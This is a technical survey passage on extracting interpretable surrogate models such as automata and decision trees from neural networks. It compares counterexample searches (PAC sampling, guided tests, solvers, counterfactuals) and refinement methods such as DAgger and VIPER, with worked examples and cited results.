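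Support-vector splits were significantly slower than flat ones in the same procedure. Starting from a k-means partition reduced the number of splits, but the clustering took about as much time as it saved.

One of the matched LSTMs had learned the even–even language badly and classified only 83% of strings correctly. Its surrogate has four states, like the correct DFA, and makes the same errors as the network.

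The clearest failure was on the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. A DFA for it needs 32 states, because it has to remember the last five symbols. The LSTM had learned this language with 99% accuracy. When the ten seconds ran out, L\* had found 28 states, but the surrogate agreed with the network on only 68% of strings.

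## Which search for counterexamples suits which network?

Searching hidden states works only on a recurrent network whose state vectors are available. People who can see only a network's outputs have to choose test inputs another way. If a feed-forward network is small and its weights are available, it is sometimes possible to prove that part of a surrogate matches the network exactly.

### Random sampling with a guarantee

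The PAC equivalence test needs only the network's outputs. Chen, Lii and colleagues (2015), in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, explain the idea with a large shipment of goods. An inspector who checks enough random items and finds no defect can be fairly confident that defects are rare. The number of samples follows in three steps:

1. Suppose the hypothesis disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of the inputs that the sampler draws. One draw then misses the disagreements with probability below 1 − ε. The probability that *m* independent draws all miss them is below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is less than e^(−ε*m*).
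2. The loop asks several equivalence queries, and each one could wrongly confirm a hypothesis. To keep the total risk below δ, the test allows a risk of δ/2 at the first query, δ/4 at the second and δ/2^*i* at query *i*.
3. Setting e^(−ε*m*) equal to δ/2^*i* and solving for *m* gives the sample size for query *i*:

*m* = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)

Chen and colleagues credit this formula to Angluin, and Mayr and Yovine applied the test to recurrent networks in 2018. Da Silva and Yovine set both ε and δ to 0.005 in most of their experiments. At these values, the first query takes 1,199 samples and the tenth takes 2,446. Making δ a thousand times smaller adds only 1,382 samples to each query, but halving ε doubles the sample size.

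The guarantee does not rule out disagreements that the sampler rarely draws. With the 28-symbol alphabet of the earlier parentheses test, a sampler drawing random six-symbol strings would produce "((()))" about once in 482 million draws.

*Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) compares three search methods on a network that had learned to recognise balanced parentheses with letters in between. The sampler drew strings of 4 to 20 symbols, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. It found two counterexamples and then accepted the third hypothesis, for which the formula requires 6,685 samples. The other two methods then found six counterexamples each, all of them balanced strings with at least three levels of nesting.

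Such strings make up only about six in a million of those the sampler draws. A surrogate that got all of them wrong and everything else right would be far more accurate than the guarantee requires, and 6,685 samples would include one of its errors only about 4% of the time. So the guarantee can hold for a surrogate that has not learned the language's defining feature. Muškardin warns that such figures can give a "false sense of security" when the sampling distribution doesn't match how people will use the model.

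A different sampler can help when random inputs are unlikely to find a counterexample. Chen and colleagues, who study ordinary programs, give the example of a branch that runs only if two 64-bit integers are both zero. Random inputs reach it with probability 2^−128. They therefore sample with a *concolic tester*, which takes a branch decision from an earlier run and computes an input that reverses it.

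The formula requires independent samples, but the tester's choices depend on its earlier ones. Chen and colleagues solve this by restarting the tester after each batch and counting each batch as one sample. The guarantee is then that another run of the same tester would probably find no counterexample. This would work for any search of a network that can be restarted from scratch, but with ε = δ = 0.005 the first equivalence query would take 1,199 complete searches.

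### Tests guided by the hypothesis

The methods that found the twelve counterexamples use the hypothesis to decide what to test. This approach treats the network as a black box. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for recurrent networks, and the thesis develops it further.

One method is a version of the W-method that draws the middle part of each test at random. The other, the *transition-focus* search, walks through the hypothesis and prefers symbols that lead to a different state. With its parameter set to 0.2, it chooses such a symbol 80% of the time. In a surrogate for balanced parentheses, letters leave the state unchanged, so the test string is mostly parentheses.

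On the surrogate that had passed the PAC test, the random W-method needed 15 to 354 tests for each counterexample, and the transition-focus search needed 1 to 14. Both also found errors in a surrogate from the abstraction method of Weiss and colleagues, which stopped in this experiment after the counterexamples "))" and "(())". The random W-method then found "((ik()fa))" in 4.6 seconds, and the transition-focus search found its first counterexample in 0.01 seconds. The abstraction method had reached eight levels of nesting in the experiments by Weiss and colleagues, but on differently trained networks.

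Muškardin also compared the searches on the seven Tomita grammars. Every network had classified all its training and validation strings correctly, and each extraction was allowed 500 seconds. The table gives the number of states in the final surrogate.

| Tomita grammar | Abstraction method | PAC sampling | Guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
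| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

L\* adds states only for real differences in the network's behaviour, so the larger surrogates capture behaviour that the smaller ones miss. Most surrogates from the abstraction method looked like perfect extractions because they matched the language that the network was supposed to learn. Except on grammar 4, however, guided tests found strings that the network misclassifies.

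The first such error is the hardest to find. In a separate run on grammar 3, random (PAC) sampling and guided testing both reached the correct five-state automaton within 13 tests. Random sampling then needed 33,929 tests to find a string on which the network differed from this automaton, while guided testing needed 1,428. Guided testing found each of the next six counterexamples in 4 to 124 tests. Random sampling needed another 20,143 and 30,111 tests for its next two, then stopped at 46 states. Later errors are easier for guided testing to find because the first one adds states to the hypothesis in the part of the input space where the network goes wrong, and guided tests can start from those states.

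Muškardin uses the number of states as a measure of accuracy, but a surrogate with more states isn't necessarily much more accurate. If random sampling takes 33,929 tests to find one disagreement, the five-state surrogate probably agrees with the network on well over 99.9% of the strings that this sampler draws. Muškardin also entered the method in a competition to extract simple models from trained networks, and won. One 18-state surrogate from the competition was wrong on only 0.0002% of the organisers' hidden test strings, but stronger guided testing still found many counterexamples and made the surrogate much larger.

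Guided testing is a good way to show that a surrogate is wrong and to find a network's unexpected errors. When it finds no counterexample, the result doesn't provide an estimate of the surrogate's probability of error, because the distribution of the tests changes with each hypothesis. The result proves that the surrogate and the network agree only if the tests form a complete W-method suite and the network's number of states has a known upper bound.

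### Following a recurrent network's hidden states

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) searches the hidden states of networks that output a number, such as the strength of the sentiment in a review. The surrogate is a *weighted automaton*, which gives every state a weight instead of being in one state at a time. Reading a symbol multiplies the list of weights by a matrix, and a final calculation turns the list into the output. A counterexample is a string on which the outputs of the network and the automaton differ by at least a chosen tolerance, 0.05 in the paper.

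The abstraction method assigns each of the network's vectors to one automaton state. Okudono and colleagues instead fit a regression that predicts the automaton's weights from the network's vector. The search keeps a queue of strings, starting with the empty string:

1. Take the most promising string from the queue. If the two outputs differ by at least the tolerance, return it as a counterexample.
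2. Otherwise, check the regression's predictions against the automaton's actual weights, and fit it again if they conflict.
3. Count the earlier strings with nearly the same predicted weights. If there are at most *M* of them, add every one-symbol extension of the current string to the queue. Strings whose predicted weights are far from all earlier ones get priority.
4. Stop when the queue is empty or the most promising string is longer than any the network could have seen in training.

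Without the length limit, the search may never stop, because it can keep reaching weights that look new. The limit makes it finish sooner but leaves longer strings untested.

Okudono and colleagues compared the regression search, which reads the network's hidden states, with trying strings in order of length. They trained networks to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states. When the training strings covered all patterns evenly, reading the hidden states brought no clear advantage. The regression search with *M* = 5 had a mean squared error of 0.00044 and took 6,394 seconds on average, while the search by length, with its largest budget, had an error of 0.00042 and took 6,549 seconds.

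The regression search did help when the training data left out some patterns. In these data, a symbol never returned after another had replaced it, so *aabccc* could occur but *aaba* could not. The search with *M* = 2 gave the lowest average error on new strings that followed the same rule. Okudono and colleagues suggest that a small *M* keeps the search away from strings unlike the training data, on which the network behaves unpredictably. Similarly, Craven's queries about unrealistic telephone faults had lowered fidelity on realistic ones.

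Their search also had trouble with nesting. On a network that scored balanced parentheses by depth, the surrogate handled one level with *M* = 5 and two levels with *M* = 15.

*Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021) uses a different surrogate, a grammar, which can describe nesting of any depth. It also changes the search for counterexamples, combining random sampling with A\*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising path first. Da Silva and Yovine point out that this search runs over the internal state of a recurrent network, so it requires white-box access and doesn't apply to transformers. They therefore replaced it with PAC sampling.

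### Asking a solver about each leaf

For a feed-forward network with a fixed number of inputs, a solver can answer the equivalence query exactly. Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box, meaning a range of values for every feature. If the leaf's label is "no", the solver searches the box for an input that the network labels "yes". It either returns a counterexample or proves that there is none. If every leaf passes, the tree and the network agree on the whole input space.

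To do this, the solver needs the network as a set of equations and inequalities. Many networks consist of *ReLUs*, units that compute a weighted sum *z* of their inputs and output *y* = max(0, *z*). Suppose *z* lies between a negative number *L* and a positive number *U* for every input in the box. A variable *a* that can only be 0 or 1 then describes the unit exactly:

*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *z*, *y* ≤ *Ua*, *y* ≤ *z* − *L*(1 − *a*)

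If *a* = 0, the first and third conditions give *y* = 0, and the second gives *z* ≤ 0. If *a* = 1, the second and fourth give *y* = *z*, and the first gives *z* ≥ 0. All the conditions are linear, so the whole check is a *mixed-integer linear program*, a standard type of problem with fast commercial solvers.

On the toy classifier, this check finds the sliver from 9.40 to 9.41 that random sampling usually misses. Suppose the tree labels everything above 7.2 "no", and the network outputs "yes" in this range when the following score is positive:

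score = ReLU(*x* − 9.400) − 2 · ReLU(*x* − 9.405) + ReLU(*x* − 9.410)

The score is 0 up to 9.400, rises to 0.005 at 9.405 and returns to 0 at 9.410. For the first unit, *z* = *x* − 9.400 lies between −2.2 and 0.6 in this leaf, so *L* = −2.2 and *U* = 0.6. If *a* is 1 for the first unit and 0 for the other two, *x* must lie between 9.400 and 9.405, and the solver can return 9.405 as a counterexample.

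Solvers don't handle strict inequalities, so the user has to ask for a score of at least some small margin instead of a score above 0. With a margin of 0.001, the solver finds the sliver. With a margin of 0.01, it would report that the leaf is correct, because the score never exceeds 0.005.

The search is difficult because each ReLU that can be either on or off within the box doubles the number of combinations, so 40 such units give about 1.1 trillion. To avoid trying them one by one, solvers first allow *a* to take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy. If this looser problem has no solution, they can rule out a whole group of combinations at once. A tree with more leaves needs more checks, but each one is usually easier because more units are always on or always off within a smaller box.

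Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-hard, even for a tree with one leaf, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time. With yes/no inputs coded as 1 and 0, ReLUs can compute "*x* and *y*" as ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1), "*x* or *y*" as 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*), and "not *x*" as 1 − *x*. A network can therefore represent any logical formula. Checking a leaf that labels everything "no" then means deciding whether any combination of inputs makes the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem.

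Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice. They report that the best mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s because of better algorithms and hardware. If a solver runs out of time, the leaf it was checking remains unproven, but the leaves that have already passed are still proven.

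### Exact extraction with counterfactuals

A solver can also return the *closest* input in a box that gets a different label. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use such counterfactuals to reconstruct decision trees and random forests exactly. They study this as an attack in which someone copies a company's model through its public interface, but the procedure is also a refinement loop:

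1. Start with a box that covers the whole input space.
2. Find the label of the box's centre, and ask for the closest input in the box with a different label.
3. If there is one, split the box at the value of each feature that differs, and add the new boxes to the list.
4. If there is none, the whole box has one label and becomes a finished leaf.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no boxes are left.

On the toy classifier, this takes nine counterfactual queries. The classifier outputs "yes" at 5, the centre of the full range, and the closest "no" is just above 7.2. Splitting there leaves two boxes. In the lower one, the centre is 3.6 and the closest "no" is just below 2.6. In the upper one, the centre is 8.6 and the closest "yes" is 9.40, the edge of the sliver. Another query finds the other edge at 9.41. The remaining five queries return nothing, which proves that the five resulting intervals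 are correct and the surrogate has 100% fidelity.

Khouna and colleagues prove a limit on the number of queries. If the target splits feature *j* at *s*ⱼ different values, their worst-case count simplifies to

2(*s*₁ + 1)(*s*₂ + 1)…(*s*ₘ + 1) − 1

For comparison, Khouna and colleagues calculate that someone who already knew the target would need 2*n* + 1 queries to verify it, where *n* is the total number of splits. With two features and three splits each, the method needs at most 31 queries, and verification needs 13. With ten features and three splits each, the numbers are 2,097,151 and 61. Khouna and colleagues also prove that no other method that repeatedly divides the input space can have a better worst-case ratio between the two.

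Their experiments went much better than the worst case. They extracted decision trees trained on datasets about income, credit, reoffending and school performance, using a mixed-integer solver to compute the counterfactuals. Their method needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the only earlier exact attack on trees, even though that attack was also given an identifier for the leaf each input reached. It also extracted random forests exactly, and the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest.

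The proof assumes that all of the target's boundaries are parallel to the axes. A ReLU network usually has slanted boundaries, which no finite number of boxes can match exactly. The procedure would keep splitting boxes along such a boundary forever unless the user sets a minimum box size. It can still certify the boxes away from the boundary, and the unfinished boxes show where the surrogate and the network might disagree.

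### Why small counterexamples help

For an automaton learner, a small counterexample is a short string, and short strings keep the number of membership queries down. When learning models of systems with random behaviour, Muškardin sorts tests by length because long queries are especially hard to sample in these systems.

After finding a counterexample, a search can also shorten it by deleting one symbol at a time and keeping each deletion that preserves the disagreement. One counterexample in Muškardin's experiment was "((gzbmcjin()weu))". If the letters don't affect the output of the network or the surrogate, deleting all eleven leaves "((()))". This takes eleven runs of the network, plus a few more for failed attempts to delete a parenthesis. The short version is easier to understand because it shows that the problem is the third level of nesting, not one of the letters.

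For a decision tree, a small counterexample is one close to a known input with the opposite label. In the first round on the toy classifier, the counterexample 9 put the upper boundary at 7.5, while the closest counterfactual to 5 puts it at 7.2 straight away.

Using the closest counterfactuals helps less when an ordinary training algorithm fits the surrogate to all the data. Khouna and colleagues tested two earlier attacks that train a surrogate on inputs and their counterfactuals, and found that both reached higher fidelity with approximate counterfactuals than with the closest ones. They attribute this to variety, since the approximate counterfactuals did not all lie right next to a boundary. An exact splitting method uses the precise position of the boundary, while a training algorithm also needs examples from the rest of the space.

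### Choosing a search

For a recurrent network with black-box access, guided tests are the best first choice, and a PAC test on realistic inputs can then quantify the remaining error. With white-box access, a search over hidden states can find further counterexamples, but guided tests should still follow it because they found errors in surrogates that the abstraction method had accepted. For a small ReLU network with a tree surrogate, random sampling can quickly find the common disagreements, and the solver can then find the rare ones and certify the finished leaves. Exact counterfactual extraction suits tree-based models best.

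| Search | Access needed | Main cost | What it can miss | What an empty search shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC sampling | Outputs | Network runs, in proportion to 1/ε | Disagreements that are rare under the sampling distribution | At most a share ε of sampled inputs disagree, with a risk of error of at most δ |
| Guided tests | Outputs | From a few to thousands of runs per counterexample | Behaviour far from the hypothesis's known states | No measurable guarantee without a limit on the network's states |
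| Search over hidden states | A recurrent network's state vectors | Network runs and repeated fitting of an approximation | Differences that the approximation hides, and strings beyond a length limit | The surrogate agrees with the network wherever the search looked |
| Solver for each leaf | Weights | Exponential in the number of undecided ReLUs in the worst case | Differences smaller than the chosen margin | The leaf is correct everywhere, up to that margin |
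| Exact counterfactuals | The closest input with a different label | Up to 2(*s*₁ + 1)…(*s*ₘ + 1) − 1 queries for tree-based models | Nothing, if the counterfactuals are exact | The box is correct everywhere |

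## Should a counterexample change one part of the surrogate or trigger a full refit?

After a search finds a counterexample, there are two basic ways to correct the surrogate. A *local patch* changes only the part the counterexample reached, for example by splitting a leaf of a tree or adding an exception to a rule set. All other outputs stay the same, but the surrogate grows with every patch. A *global refit* trains a new surrogate on the old data together with the counterexample. This can correct the outputs for many similar inputs at once, but it can also undo earlier corrections and change the whole surrogate.

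A patch to one part of the surrogate is safer when the error is isolated, but a refit works better when the surrogate is also wrong on many inputs near the counterexample. The toy classifier has an example of each case. The table compares a refit with the smallest possible patch, an exception for one number.

| Counterexample | Fidelity before | After an exception | After a refit |
|---|---|---|---|
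| 3, near the lower boundary | 87.9% | 87.9% | 95.9% |
| 9.405, in the sliver | 99.9% | 99.9% | 92.1% |

Running the network at a few more points can tell these cases apart. The surrogate is also wrong at 2.9 and 3.1, but it is right at 9.305 and 9.505. A binary search with seven runs on each side of 9.405 then finds the sliver's edges to within a thousandth, so a patch can match the sliver almost exactly.

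L\* combines features of a partial update and a full refit. It splits only the states that a counterexample shows to be wrong, but it tests every row of its observation table with the new suffix. In the run on the even–even language, L\* tested 13 prefixes with the suffix *b* and split one state. Hypotheses from Angluin's version agree with every answer in the table, although the labels of other strings can change. By contrast, a refitted tree with limited depth may be wrong on its own training data.

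### How much weight should a counterexample get?

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 ordinary inputs and 10 counterexamples, and the tree has room for one more test. Test A would correct 50 ordinary inputs, and test B would correct all 10 counterexamples. The training algorithm picks the test that corrects the inputs with the greatest total weight.

| | Each counterexample counts once | Each counterexample counts 20 times |
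|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples' share of the total weight | 10 of 1,010 (1%) | 200 of 1,200 (17%) |
| Weight that test A corrects | 50 | 50 |
| Weight that test B corrects | 10 | 200 |
| Test chosen | A | B |
| Inputs still wrong | 10 counterexamples | 50 ordinary inputs |

With equal weights, the refit leaves every counterexample uncorrected. Weighting each counterexample above 5 makes the refit correct them, but the tree then loses the test needed for ordinary inputs. At a weight of 20, unweighted fidelity on the 1,010 inputs falls from 99.0% to 95.0%. That can be worthwhile if errors on the counterexamples are especially serious.

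The number of counterexamples in a dataset depends on how long the search ran, so it is a poor measure of how common such inputs are. A solver could return ten counterexamples from a region where random inputs almost never fall. If the aim is fidelity on random inputs, even a weight of 1 for each of these counterexamples is too high.

### DAgger refits on the states a surrogate reaches

The best-known refit loops extract *control policies*, which choose an action in each state of a game or machine. Each action affects which states come next, so a surrogate's mistakes can lead it to states that the source network never visits. A surrogate trained only on the network's own runs has no data about those states.

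*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how such errors compound. A surrogate that errs with probability ε on the states the network visits can make up to *T*²ε mistakes on average in a run of *T* steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the error rate stayed constant.

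Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects data where the surrogate actually goes:

1. Run the current surrogate and record the states it visits. In the first round, run the network instead.
2. Run the network on each of these states to get its action.
3. Add the labelled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new surrogate on the whole dataset.
5. Repeat, and at the end keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

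Every recorded state where the surrogate and the network choose different actions is a counterexample. DAgger also keeps the states where they agree, so a later refit is less likely to lose those agreements. Each new surrogate visits different states, so the distribution that matters for fidelity changes in each round.

### What DAgger's guarantee requires

DAgger's guarantee concerns a surrogate's error on the states it visits itself. Let ℓ*ᵢ*(π) be the error of a surrogate π on the states visited in round *i*, and let πᵢ be the surrogate used in that round. A training method is *no-regret* if this difference shrinks to zero as the number of rounds *N* grows:

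(1/*N*) Σ ℓ*ᵢ*(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/*N*) Σ ℓ*ᵢ*(π)

The first term is the average error of the surrogates the loop used. The second is the average error of the best single surrogate, chosen with hindsight. Suppose the best single surrogate has an error of 2% and the difference has fallen to 1%. The loop's surrogates then average 3%, so at least one of them has an error of at most 3% on the states it visits itself.

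Refitting on all the data is no-regret if the error measure is strongly convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. As the dataset grows, each new round then changes the best surrogate only slightly. Decision trees don't meet this condition, because a small change in the data can replace one test with a very different one. Ordinary tree training is also greedy, meaning it chooses one test at a time, so it may miss the best tree for the data.

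*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) acknowledges that decision trees lack the guarantee DAgger needs, and uses the same kind of loop as a heuristic. Even a no-regret method would only approach the best surrogate of the permitted kind, so if every small tree imitates the network badly, the guarantee allows a large error.

### VIPER weights states by the cost of a mistake

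The algorithm that Bastani and colleagues introduced, VIPER, adds a step to DAgger before each refit. It resamples the dataset so that states where a mistake could be costly appear more often. The weight of a state *s* is

*V*(*s*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *V*(*s*) is the total reward the network can expect from *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward if the next action is *a* and the network takes over afterwards. If a network doesn't provide these values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability it gives each action.

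In the cart-pole task, for example, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Suppose a wrong push loses 2 points when the pole is vertical, because the network can easily recover, and 40 points when the pole is about to fall. VIPER then draws the second state 20 times as often as the first. The weight depends on the worst possible action, even if the current tree would make a much milder mistake.

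These weights favour reward over fidelity. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor in which the network goes left, then turns down just before the end to collect a large reward. A surrogate that always goes left disagrees with the network in only one state, but it misses the turn and gets nothing. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees in every state except the last, yet it reaches a reward almost as large at the other end. VIPER's measure ranks the second surrogate higher, although that surrogate describes the network's behaviour very badly.

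In a 2018 comparison on the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger. Both methods used a few numbers to describe each state, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. The table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Pong score | Nodes, DAgger | Nodes, VIPER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127 | 31 |
| 20 | 3,459 | 127 |
| 21 (perfect) | 7,967 | 769 |

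### Later evaluations found little gain for small trees

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, could not reproduce VIPER's advantage on the original Atari version of Pong. Trees with the same number of nodes scored about the same on average whether or not they were trained with VIPER's weights. The researchers suggest three possible reasons: their network may not have provided accurate reward estimates, their trees could compare two features in one test, and they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth.

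*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams et al., 2024) compared VIPER with a simple version of DAgger on three control tasks. The table shows average reward over 25 runs (higher is better).

| Task | Tree depth | DAgger | VIPER | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 5 | 446 | 457 | 500 |
| Cart-pole | 8 | 476 | 480 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 5 | −97 | −77 | −72 |
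| Acrobot | 8 | −75 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | 5 | −197 | −200 | 241 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −150 | −169 | 241 |

On cart-pole and lunar lander, extra depth affected the reward more than the weights did. VIPER had achieved a perfect score on cart-pole in 2018 with only three nodes, but that version of the task ended after 200 steps instead of 500 and was less random. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the comparison and again concludes that VIPER's sampling does not improve interpretable trees.

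The evidence is stronger for collecting data from the surrogate's own runs. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) extracted about 40,000 surrogates, including trees, linear models and small networks. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger clearly beat training once on the network's own runs. VIPER's weights gave the best results on Atari games, but only about 400 of the surrogates were for these games.

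### Some refits fail because the tree is too small

In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) tested how far VIPER's trees fall short of the best possible tree of the same size. They gave VIPER an exactly optimal policy to imitate instead of a neural network. For comparison, they used a solver to search directly for the tree with three levels of tests that earns the most reward. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1.

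- **Frozen lake.** The agent must cross a slippery 12-by-12 grid without falling into a hole. VIPER scored 0.19 and the solver 0.68. The optimal policy often visits the right side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its few leaves to imitate it there. But the small tree never reached that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left.
- **XOR.** The right action depends on two features in such a way that neither is informative alone. The solver's tree scored 1.00, so a tree of this size can represent an optimal policy. VIPER scored 0.34. Vos and Verwer point out that greedy tree training is notoriously bad at this problem.

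More refits would not reliably solve either problem. In the frozen-lake task, the tree was too small to imitate the whole policy, and DAgger's data still included the states from the optimal policy's first run. In the XOR task, a suitable tree existed but the training algorithm didn't find it.

The solver matched or beat VIPER on 11 of the 13 tasks after two hours. However, direct optimisation can't replace a surrogate, because a tree trained only for reward may behave quite differently from the network. Direct optimisation doesn't always earn more reward, either. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that VIPER often beats a different direct method when VIPER's source network has learned a good policy.

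Another response to limited size is to give up on some states. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to teams of agents, each with a tree of at most six levels. While growing the trees, it predicts which action each finished tree will choose. It drops a state from the training data if too few trees would choose their networks' actions there, because one agent's correct action may achieve little when its teammates get theirs wrong. This may improve the team's performance, but it removes some of the disagreements that a search for counterexamples is supposed to find.

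### A refit can change the whole tree

Suppose that, at the top of a tree, a test on feature *a* corrects 120 inputs and a test on feature *b* corrects 118. If *b* also corrects three new counterexamples that *a* does not, a full refit puts *b* at the top. Each branch then receives different inputs, so every test below may change. Someone who had studied the old tree would have to study the new one from the start, even if fidelity hardly changed.

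Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) argue in *Approximation Trees* that the stability of a tree's structure matters more for some uses than for others. A tree that replaces the original model shows how each prediction is made, even if its structure is partly due to chance. But if people use the tree to learn about the original model, another sample should lead to the same explanation.

Their method makes a tree more stable by drawing more inputs before choosing each test. It compares the best test with the alternatives and estimates the probability *p* that a new sample of the same size would favour a different one. If *p* is above the accepted risk α, the required sample size is approximately

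*n*′ = *n* · (*z*α / *z*p)²,

where *n* is the current sample size and *z*α and *z*p are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds with probabilities α and *p*. With 1,000 inputs, *p* = 20% and α = 5%, the method needs about 3,800 inputs. Two almost equally good tests can require an enormous sample, so Zhou and colleagues set a maximum.

The calculation assumes that old and new samples come from the same distribution, but the counterexamples in a refinement loop depend on the current surrogate's mistakes. Adding them may therefore change a test that would stay the same after any number of new random samples.

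Fidelity scores don't reveal this kind of instability, because two trees can give the same outputs through different tests. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) measures the structural difference between two trees by finding the best match between their paths. In a refinement loop, the same measure could show how much a refit changes the tree's structure. A refit can also make old errors return, so it helps to run each new tree on all earlier counterexamples. A patch can then correct any that the tree still gets wrong.

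### Repairing a tree by hand

Bastani and colleagues locally patched a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle. The tree had a perfect score in test games, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from this position.

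They examined the failure and found a region of states where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They then added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region. The solver proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

A local patch to a control policy leaves the tree's outputs outside the region unchanged, but the new action can lead to states that the old tree never reached, where the tree may have other errors. The whole game therefore had to be checked again.

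The patch corrected a violation of the rule "never miss the ball", and the researchers chose the new action for safety. A patch meant to improve fidelity would instead use the network's action, even if it were bad. Bastani and colleagues leave automatic repair to future work, and neither they nor the later evaluations of VIPER compare patches with refits on the same counterexamples.

### Adapting the surrogate to each input

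*Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) introduces ILLUME, which makes local adjustments without adding leaves or exceptions. It trains a neural network, the *meta-encoder*, to produce a separate table of weights *W*(*x*) for each input *x*. Multiplying the input by these weights gives new features, *z* = *W*(*x*)*x*. A single simple surrogate, such as a linear model or a decision tree, then predicts the original model's output from *z*.

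Suppose the surrogate scores a loan application as 3*z*. For one applicant, the meta-encoder might give *z* = 0.5 × income − 0.1 × debt, so the score is 1.5 × income − 0.3 × debt. For another, it might give *z* = 0.1 × income − 0.4 × debt, so the score is 0.3 × income − 1.2 × debt. The surrogate is the same in both cases, but income has the larger weight for the first applicant and debt for the second.

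ILLUME has no counterexample loop and does not repair individual errors. Correcting a disagreement would probably require retraining the meta-encoder, which could change the explanations for other inputs. The surrogate stays small, but part of its behaviour depends on another neural network, so a reader can follow the calculation for one applicant without being able to tell which weights the next applicant will get.

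## Under what conditions does the loop converge?

The choice between a patch and a refit affects how quickly a surrogate improves, but whether it reaches full agreement with the network depends mainly on two conditions. Some surrogate of the permitted kind must match the network exactly, and the search must find a disagreement whenever one exists. The table shows what happens when both conditions hold and when one fails.

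| Situation | Does the loop end? | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted surrogate matches the network, and the search is exact | Yes, for automata and for any finite class | 100% |
| No surrogate matches, but surrogates can grow without limit | No | Can approach 100% but never reaches full agreement |
| No surrogate matches, and their size has a limit | No, and old mistakes can return | At most that of the best permitted surrogate |
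| The search can miss disagreements | Yes, if the user stops when a search finds nothing | Unknown, or estimated for one input distribution |

### A matching surrogate and an exact search

Ozaki (2021), in *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies*, calls a class of targets *exactly learnable* if a single learner always halts with a correct hypothesis for every target in the class, whatever counterexamples a truthful teacher returns. Regular languages are exactly learnable because L\* finds the target within a limited number of equivalence queries. Every finite class is also exactly learnable. Each counterexample rules out at least the current hypothesis, so a learner that only proposes surrogates consistent with all earlier counterexamples eventually runs out of wrong ones.

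*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) analyses a fast strategy called the *halving algorithm*. The learner keeps every candidate that fits the counterexamples so far and labels each input by a majority vote of these candidates. Each counterexample shows that the majority was wrong, so it eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. Starting with *N* candidates, the learner needs at most log₂ *N* counterexamples.

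A decision tree with seven tests on 40 yes/no features can have any of 429 shapes, with 40^7 ways to choose the tests and 2^8 ways to label the leaves, which makes about 18 quadrillion trees. If one of them matches the network, the halving algorithm needs at most 53 counterexamples, even though there are 1.1 trillion possible inputs.

A vote among quadrillions of trees is not a readable surrogate, and Angluin (1988) points out in *Queries and Concept Learning* that keeping such a list is infeasible in most domains. Restricting the hypotheses to the target class can greatly increase the number of queries. Angluin's example is again a target that accepts a single secret string. If every hypothesis must also accept exactly one string, the teacher can return the hypothesis's own string as the counterexample, which rules out only that hypothesis. For 20-bit strings, the learner may need 1,048,575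 equivalence queries, whereas the majority vote, which rejects every string, needs only one counterexample.

Some readable classes avoid this problem. Suppose a network outputs "yes" whenever at least one rule from an unknown set applies, and each rule has at most two conditions. With 40 yes/no features, there are 3,200 possible rules. Angluin's method starts with all of them and deletes the wrong ones:

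1. The first surrogate outputs "yes" for every input, so any counterexample is an input that the network labels "no".
2. The learner deletes every rule that covers the counterexample. The first counterexample removes 820 rules.
3. The correct rules always survive, because they never cover an input that the network labels "no". A deletion therefore never introduces a new error.
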